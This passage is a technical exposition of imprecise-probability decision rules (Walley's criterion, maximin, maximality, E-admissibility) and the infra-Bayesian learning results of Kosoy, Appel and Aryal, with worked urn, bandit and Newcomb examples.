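In the three-state example, h⟨0, g⟩ is 0 and Q is 0.6, so a value of 2/3 corresponds to a guaranteed expected payoff of 0.4 for the whole plan. Receiving 0.5 in state 1 raises the guarantee from 0 to 0.4, and a further 0.5 raises it only to 0.6, so half the payment secures two thirds of the improvement. This fraction is a sensible thing to record about a plan, but it has little to do with what 0.5 is worth to someone who is about to receive it.

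An agent that uses the functional to choose does not make the losing purchase. Paying 0.6 for a sure 0.5 leaves it with −0.1, which has the value −2/15, while refusing has the value 0. A buying price, as Wheeler explains, compares a gamble with the status quo of receiving nothing. The price that the agent would really pay for f is therefore the largest c for which

h(f − c | B, g) ≥ 0.

The highest price the agent would pay for f can be far from the value of f. When yellow pays 0, the updated functional is f(red) + 2 min { f(black), 0 }, and a bet on red has the value 1. Buying that bet for 0.9 would leave the agent with 0.1 on red and −0.9 on black, which has the value −1.7. The highest price it would pay for the bet is 1/3. The generalized Bayes rule gives the same price because, with g = 0, the condition above is the equation that defines that rule.

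Prices found in this way are always centered convex previsions. Adding a sure payment to f raises the price by the same amount, a gamble that pays more never has a lower price, and concavity of h makes the price concave. The price of the zero gamble is 0 because a sure loss has a negative value. So every infradistribution determines prices that avoid sure loss, but one has to solve for them.

Two of Walley's three assumptions about acceptable transactions still hold. The agent refuses any gamble that loses in every state, and it accepts any gamble that pays at least as much as one it accepts. However, it may refuse sums and multiples of acceptable gambles. Suppose again that yellow pays 1, and that a gamble loses 1 on red and wins 1 on black. Its updated value is 1/3, so the agent accepts it. Three of these gambles together have a value of −1/3, because winnings above 1 on black add nothing,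 so the agent refuses them.

Even with payoffs in linear utility, the size of the bet matters here because the payoff on yellow stays at 1 while the bet grows. If the payoff on yellow also tripled, the guaranteed value of the whole plan would triple from 1/3 to 1. The original belief state still satisfies Walley's axioms, and homogeneity fails only when one scales part of a plan but not the rest.

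When every distribution gives the observation the same probability, the updated value of a gamble is the highest price the agent would pay for it. Adding c to every payoff on B then raises the plan's expected value by the same amount under every distribution, so the updated functional is C-additive. White's painted coin is an example, since each side comes up with probability 1/2 whatever one believes about the proposition. The agent still might not pay twice as much for twice the stake.

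### Preferences that leave some pairs unranked

Walley's prices do not by themselves support maximin. What they support is a preference for f over f′ when

L(f − f′) > 0,

because, as Troffaes puts it, the person would then pay a strictly positive price to have f instead of f′. Maximin compares L(f) with L(f′) instead. By superadditivity, L(f) ≥ L(f − f′) + L(f′), so whenever Walley's criterion favours f, maximin does too. The converse fails, and many pairs that maximin ranks are left unranked by Walley's criterion.

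The bets on red and black from the urn are such a pair. Suppose yellow pays t whichever colour the agent chooses. The red plan minus the black plan pays 1 on red, −1 on black and 0 on yellow, because t cancels. This difference has lower expectation −1/3, and so does its opposite, so neither plan is preferred, whatever the value of t. After the agent learns "not yellow", the two differences have lower expectations of −1/3 and −1, so the bets remain unranked.

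The agreement before and after the announcement is general. Two plans that both pay g outside B differ by 1_B (f − f′), whose expected value under P is

P(B) E_P(f − f′ | B).

If B has positive lower probability, this is positive for every P in the credal set exactly when E_P(f − f′ | B) is. So under Walley's criterion, the generalized Bayes rule neither reverses a preference between such plans nor creates a new one. The reversal on the urn comes from combining maximin with that rule, not from credal sets alone. The earlier argument that consistency requires more than a credal set does not apply here, because its first premise was that the agent ranks plans by lower expectation.

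The drawback of this consistency is that Walley's criterion doesn't settle Ellsberg's choices. It permits betting on red and then on black-or-yellow, but it equally permits the opposite choices. This lack of preference is not the same as indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a small improvement breaks a tie between equally good options but may not settle a choice between incomparable ones. Adding a sure 0.1 to the bet on red still leaves it unranked against black, because the lower expectation of the difference only rises from −1/3 to −7/30.

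Under the rule called maximality, an option is acceptable if no other available option is preferred to it in this way. E-admissibility is stricter and keeps only options that have the highest expected value under at least one distribution. Interval dominance is looser and rejects an option only if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of another option. Troffaes compares the rules on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7.

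| Option | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | none |
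| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximin, maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | interval dominance |

Maximality rejects option 6 because option 1 is better by 0.3 on tails and worse by only 0.1 on heads, so option 1 has a higher expected value even if heads has probability 0.7. E-admissibility rejects option 5 as well as option 6. Maximin selects option 5, but at least one of options 1, 2 and 3 has a higher expected value whatever the probability of heads. The disagreement over option 5 disappears if the agent can randomize. Choosing option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails. Maximality then rejects option 5 too, and maximin selects the mixture.

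Troffaes proves that a maximin choice is always maximal, so maximin never selects an option that Walley's criterion forbids. Maximin goes further than the criterion warrants, usually selecting a single option even under complete ignorance, but it maximizes the guaranteed expected payoff. An agent that follows maximality may take option 1, which guarantees only 1.12, when it could have guaranteed 2.35. This is a serious drawback for a theory meant to prove lower bounds on performance.

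### Ending up with a dominated plan

An agent that may choose freely among unranked options can do badly over several choices. *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) gives an abstract example with three gambles. In a concrete example using the urn, the agent is first offered a bet on red with a bonus, which pays 1.1 on red and 0.1 on the other colours. If it declines, it will choose between the ordinary bets on red and black.

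The bonus bet and the bet on black are unranked, so the agent may decline the bonus bet, intending to bet on black. But red and black are also unranked, so at the second choice the agent may bet on red instead. It then holds a bet that pays 0.1 less in every state than the bonus bet it declined. Each choice was permissible, and the agent learned nothing new between them.

A maximin agent takes the bonus at once, because the bonus bet's lower expectation is 13/30, against 1/3 for red and 0 for black. This apparent advantage of a complete ranking depends on the agent observing nothing before the second choice. Suppose yellow pays 1 in addition to any bonus, and someone announces whether the ball is yellow before the second choice. The plan to choose black now has a lower expectation of 2/3, while the bonus bet, which pays 1.1 on red or yellow and 0.1 on black, has 13/30, so a maximin agent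 declines the bonus. If it then hears "not yellow" and applies the generalized Bayes rule, it switches to red and again holds a dominated plan. Maximality permits this outcome but doesn't require it, whereas maximin with the generalized Bayes rule does, unless the agent foresees the switch.

One remedy is to choose a complete plan at the start and carry it out. Maximality applied to complete plans rules out "decline, then red", because the bonus bet is better in every state. Huntley and Troffaes caution that only the agent's own resolve keeps it to such a plan, and that the method is most convincing when the agent cannot change its mind, for instance because it has left instructions for others to follow.

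The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld proposed that the agent treat a later choice among unranked options as a chance event about which it knows nothing. In the urn example, this still allows the agent to decline the bonus, since its later choice might turn out to be black. The agent could instead remember what it declined and refuse to take anything worse. Its choice would then depend on an option that is no longer available, much as an infra-Bayesian agent's choice depends on payoffs in states that an observation has ruled out.

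Breaking ties by lower expectation does not help either, because the reversal returns if the agent chooses between red and black this way both before and after the announcement.

### Backward induction

For a large problem, comparing all complete plans is impractical, because their number grows exponentially with the number of successive choices. Backward induction instead starts with the last choices and, at each one, discards the options that the decision rule rejects given what the agent would know by then. It combines the remaining options into longer plans, applies the rule again, and continues back to the first choice. The method succeeds if it always leaves the same plans as applying the rule to all complete plans at once.

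The example in *Normal form backward induction for decision trees with coherent lower previsions* (Huntley and Troffaes, 2011) is a walk in the Lake District. Taking a waterproof is worth 10 if it rains and 15 if it stays dry, and leaving it at home is worth 5 if it rains and 20 if it stays dry. A newspaper forecast costs c. It predicts rain with probability 0.6, and the probability of rain is 0.7 if the forecast predicts it and 0.2 otherwise. The walker gives this distribution a weight of 0.9 and allows any distribution to take the remaining 0.1.

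There are six plans, four of which include buying the newspaper. When we work backwards using maximality, following the forecast is the only acceptable choice after either prediction, so only one of those four plans remains. Finally, we compare it with the two plans that don't include buying the newspaper.

| Cost of the newspaper | Acceptable plans under maximality |
|---|---|
| below 0.58 | buy it and follow the forecast |
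| between 0.58 and 1.58 | any of the three |
| above 1.58 | don't buy it, with or without the waterproof |

With the single distribution, the walker would buy the newspaper at any cost up to 1.2. Maximin over complete plans also gives a single threshold, 0.58, above which the walker takes the waterproof.

Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction works for maximality and E-admissibility if no event has lower probability 0. Without that condition, it can fail even for a single distribution, because a plan can include a bad choice after an event of probability 0 and still have the highest expected value. For interval dominance and maximin, backward induction can fail even when all probabilities are positive.

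The criteria differ in how they treat payoffs that two plans share. Maximality is based on the difference between the plans, and E-admissibility compares them under one distribution at a time, so shared payoffs cancel in both. Interval dominance and maximin evaluate each plan separately, and the shared part can change which distribution is worst. In Huntley and Troffaes's example for interval dominance, an event B has probability 1/2 and an independent event A has a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. After B, one option is worth 1 and another between 2 and 3, so interval dominance rejects the first. If both plans also pay 4 when A happens without B, the complete plans are worth between 1 and 2 and between 1.5 and 3. These ranges overlap, so interval dominance no longer rejects the first.

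For maximin the failure can be worse, because backward induction may discard the best plan. In the urn with the bonus, an agent that works backwards sees that it would choose red after "not yellow", so it drops the plan that ends in black, which has a guaranteed value of 2/3. It then compares the bonus bet, at 13/30, with the plan that ends in red, at 1/3, and takes the bonus.

Interval dominance is still useful as a filter. With n options, it requires 2n lower and upper expectations, while maximality requires n² − n. Huntley and Troffaes show that one can run backward induction with interval dominance and then apply maximality to the remaining plans without losing any maximal plan. If the credal set is wide, however, interval dominance eliminates few options at each stage, and too many plans may remain to handle. Huntley and Troffaes also note that maximality and E-admissibility can let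 an agent pay for information that appears irrelevant.

Subtree perfectness, as Huntley and Troffaes call it, is a stronger property than success in backward induction. It requires the acceptable options at a later choice to be the same whether one considers that choice alone or as part of the larger problem. They prove that a rule has this property only if it ranks all options, with ties allowed, and shared payoffs never affect the ranking. Maximality and E-admissibility do not rank all options, as the bonus bet illustrates. Maximin does, but shared payoffs can change its ranking.

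The infra-Bayesian update violates subtree perfectness by design, because the ranking after an observation depends on what the agent would have received had the observation been different. Huntley and Troffaes consider subtree perfectness desirable but acknowledge that Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen have defended violating it while keeping to one's plans. Maximin agents that use the update keep to their plans, but backward induction still doesn't work for them. To solve one branch, they need g, which depends on their choices in the other branches, as in the game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS.

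## Which parts of the theory later work has used

Kosoy and Appel extended credal sets so that an agent could update and still keep to its plans. Learning may not require this extension. In the discussion under Abram's *[Closed] Job Offering*, a 2022 advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism, one commenter wrote that the theory's guarantees had required a good update rule. Kosoy doubted this, replying that such a rule is nice to have but that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice. Kosoy had only begun to work on such algorithms then. The algorithms Kosoy and Appel have published since use credal sets without constants.

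### Learning with credal sets

A crisp hypothesis h assigns to each policy π a credal set of possible histories. Let V_h(π) be the lowest expected reward per step over that set. The regret of π under h is

R_h(π) = max V_h − V_h(π),

where the maximum is over all policies. It measures how far the policy's guarantee falls short of the best guarantee available to an agent that knew h. A class of hypotheses is learnable if there are policies, one for each time horizon, whose regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as the horizon grows.

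Suppose a countable class of hypotheses is learnable, rewards are bounded, and each hypothesis h has a prior weight ζ_h > 0. An agent that chooses the policy π maximizing Σ ζ_h V_h(π) also minimizes the weighted average regret. Its average regret is therefore at most that of the policies that learn the class, and theirs tends to 0. Since regret is never negative, the regret R_h(π) under each hypothesis is at most the average regret divided by ζ_h, so it also tends to 0. The agent therefore learns the class, although it chooses one policy at the start and never updates. Its belief state is crisp because it is a mixture of crisp hypotheses.

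Comparing all policies is rarely practical, so the next step is to find simpler algorithms with explicit bounds. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and observes an outcome that determines its reward. Each arm has an unknown credal set, rather than the single unknown distribution of outcomes it would have in an ordinary bandit problem. In every round, an adversary may pick any distribution from that set based on the whole history.

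In one of Kosoy's examples, the agent sets the traffic lights at two intersections. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split can change from day to day with the weather, the films or the lights. The problem has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn, except that the agent also has to learn the total.

Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and selects the one with the highest guaranteed reward. It pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough, discards the hypotheses that do not fit the average, and starts again. If the selected hypothesis fits the average, the agent has earned roughly the reward guaranteed under that hypothesis, which is at least the reward guaranteed under the true one. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the selected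 hypothesis, and the set shrinks.

Over N rounds, the total regret is at most about √N, so the average regret per round falls like 1/√N. These rates ignore logarithms and a factor that depends on the class of hypotheses but not on the number of arms. The bound on total regret improves to a multiple of ln N if there is a gap, meaning that whenever an over-optimistic hypothesis recommends the wrong arm, the expected outcomes it allows for that arm are at least a fixed distance from those the true hypothesis allows.

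Both bounds require affine credal sets, meaning those defined by linear equations. The urn's credal set is affine, because its only condition is that red has probability 1/3. The ceiling set from the football match is not, because "a draw has probability at most 1/3" is an inequality. For a coin, the only affine credal sets are single distributions and the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance.

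This requirement would be hard to drop altogether. For one family of hypotheses defined by inequalities in D dimensions, Kosoy proves that regret grows at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)), up to a constant factor. The exponent is 0.9 for D = 21 and approaches 1 as D grows, so no upper bound with a fixed exponent below 1 holds for every D.

Kosoy formulates the bandit problem in Walley's vocabulary, with a credal set for each arm and a lower prevision that defines regret. The algorithm learns by discarding hypotheses and never conditions a belief state, so every measure's total mass stays at 1. Neither the formulation nor the algorithm uses the constant term.

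### Beyond affine sets

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, allow any closed convex set of distributions for each action. They adapt the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary models. The agent starts each round with a prediction for every action. Some hypotheses imply more reward than the prediction does, but the agent's observations would barely distinguish those hypotheses from the prediction. The coefficient is the largest shortfall in reward that such a hypothesis can cause when the agent randomizes its action optimally. With credal sets, a hypothesis fits a prediction when the predicted distribution lies in or near the hypothesis's set.

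The predictions come from a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits when the market's predictions lie outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so the bettor for a true hypothesis cannot keep winning. This limits how inaccurate the predictions can be.

When hypotheses are credal sets rather than single distributions, a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still overstate the reward. For example, an arm might always yield 0.8 while the market keeps predicting 0.9, which is consistent with the true hypothesis that the arm yields at least 0.7. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor who profits from such overestimates, so the overestimates cannot continue for long either.

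The method improves on earlier bounds in two settings. In the table, T is the number of rounds or episodes, Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of linear conditions. The second row covers tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, in which each pair of state and action has a credal set for what happens next. The table omits logarithms and, in the first row, geometric factors that both bounds share.

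| Setting | Earlier bound | New bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with affine credal sets | Z² √(WT) | Z √(WT) |
| Episodic tasks with credal sets for transitions | H² (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | H √(S³AT) |

One factor of H in the earlier episodic bound comes from a different reward scale. After adjusting for this, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds about S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten states and five actions, that is about 50 million episodes. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve regret of order √T.

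The episodic result covers credal sets defined by inequalities. It is consistent with Kosoy's lower bound, because the example behind that bound has an arm for every point of a sphere, and the episodic bound grows with the number of actions.

Appel and Kosoy's belief states contain only probability distributions and no constants. Appel and Kosoy use measures with total mass below 1 only as weights on hypotheses. With these weights, a hypothesis that is somewhat too far from the prediction counts partially in the coefficient instead of being ignored.

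All these bounds compare the agent with what it could have guaranteed, which can be much less than the best it could have done in hindsight. For episodic tasks with credal sets, regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Learning is feasible here partly because the agent only has to approach what it could have guaranteed, which may be very little under a hypothesis with wide credal sets.

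*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* also uses credal sets for transitions and includes an algorithm that computes an optimal policy for a finite horizon. If each state-action pair has its own credal set, the belief about whole histories is rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, so an agent can plan one step at a time without constants.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) goes further and drops probabilities. Each hypothesis gives a set of allowed labels for each input, which is the kind of information a sharp infradistribution contains. The learner may predict several labels at once, and it makes a mistake if none of them is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible bound on the number of mistakes in N rounds is of order 1, √N or N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

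### An agent that stores the constants

Aryal and colleagues' agent stores constants in its finite list of corner a-measures. It combines two belief states by mixing them if it has prior weights for them, and by taking their infimum if it doesn't.

To keep the measures manageable, the agent stores them in a form suited to the problem. For an arm that pays 0 or 1, a measure is a list of possible reward probabilities pᵢ with weights cᵢ, and the history reduces to the number of pulls N and the number of rewards R. Any particular sequence with those counts has probability

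Σ cᵢ pᵢᴿ (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ.

The update before normalization is linear and creates no new corners, so the list of a-measures does not grow as the agent learns. At each step the agent computes the lowest value of every policy on a finite grid and follows the policy whose lowest value is highest. With one a-measure in the list, the agent's choices exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

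The first test of worst-case behaviour is a bandit with two arms. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process picks new probabilities before every step, so past rewards don't help predict future ones. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. If the first arm's probability is 0.7 and the second's is 0.4, the agent earns 0.3 less reward per step on average than it would from the first arm.

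The baselines are Bayesian agents, each certain of one corner of the allowed range. The agent certain that the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm, and loses 0.5 per step if they are really 0.3 and 0.8. However, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, the second arm is better at the other three corners and under a uniform prior over the range. They argue that a Bayesian agent needs a prior, which the intervals do not supply. A maximin agent with an ordinary credal set would also pull the second arm, so the constants make no difference in this experiment.

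The infra-Bayesian agent never switches arms, so its regret relative to the better arm can grow linearly. But it has no regret under the definition in Kosoy's thesis, because it always earns at least the guaranteed 0.4 on average.

In a second bandit problem, the agent can learn. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better-paying arm occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm pays more, but does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares this agent with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

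| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, barely helps when the prior is wrong, still leaving a median regret of 595.2. When most worlds are safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution increases its regret. Each pull of the weaker arm then adds 0.4 on average, so a median regret of 39.6 corresponds to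 99 such pulls.

The constants could matter in this experiment, since the agent updates while it is still unsure whether the world is safe. But Aryal and colleagues compared this agent only with Bayesian agents that have a single prior. They did not test an agent that starts with the same set and applies the generalized Bayes rule, so the results show the effect of caution without isolating the effect of the constants.

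The third experiment is Newcomb's problem, in which an agent takes either an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box contains $1. The opaque box contains $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. Suppose the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, and the predictor, which can read p, has accuracy α. The predictor then expects the agent to take one box with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, so the agent's expected reward is

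11 − 10α + p(20α − 11).

This rises with p if α is above 0.55 and falls if α is below it. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above that threshold and both boxes below it, as it should. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes even when the predictor is accurate, reasoning that its choice cannot change what they contain. An agent that follows evidential decision theory also takes one box when the predictor is accurate, although Aryal and colleagues argue that it does so for the wrong reason.

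The agent knows the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it has nothing to learn and its measures never change. It succeeds because it compares whole policies and lets its belief depend on the policy. A single distribution for each policy, with no constant, would be enough for this.

The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues leave multi-step decisions to future work. Such decisions, like those in the game with COPY and REVERSE HEADS, would test the constants better.

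### Measures with mass below 1

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, uses measures of varying mass for a different purpose. Its agent regards itself as part of the universe and forms beliefs about which computations the universe runs, including its own program. A hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, represented by a closed convex set of measures with total mass at most 1. At least one measure in the set has mass exactly 1, and the set is downward-closed, so if it contains a measure, it contains every smaller one. The agent minimizes the highest expected loss over the set.

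These sets are cohomogeneous infradistributions in another notation. For a gamble f with payoffs in [0,1], let the loss be 1 − f. Under a measure m with total mass λ, the expected loss is λ − m(f). Subtracting this from 1 gives m(f) + (1 − λ), which is the value of the pair (m, 1 − λ). The mass determines the constant, so the notation can omit it. Downward closure corresponds to upper completion, because removing mass never raises the expected loss.

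Masses below 1 arise when the agent works out which computations the universe runs. To test a claim that the physical world settles certain facts about computations, Kosoy and Appel reassign the programs' outputs in every possible way. Each time, they discard the probability of any combination that contradicts those facts and require the remainder, whose mass can be below 1, to belong to the original hypothesis.

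The test is uninformative if the hypothesis is a single distribution, because it implies, roughly, that every program is always running. Physicalism therefore needs sets of measures, but Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved any improved regret bounds for it.

In the discussion of the job offer, Kosoy left open which class between crisp and fully general infradistributions the theory needs. Physicalism seemed to work better with cohomogeneous infradistributions, while the first learning results pointed to affine ones, a narrower class than the crisp ones. For a logic based on infradistributions, Kosoy thought affine ones might allow efficient algorithms and cohomogeneous ones would make conjunction ("and") continuous. Appel and Kosoy's later bounds extend the learning results from affine sets to all closed convex sets, though not efficiently. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* uses the same kind of sets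 as physicalism, but an appendix explains why conjunction is not continuous there.
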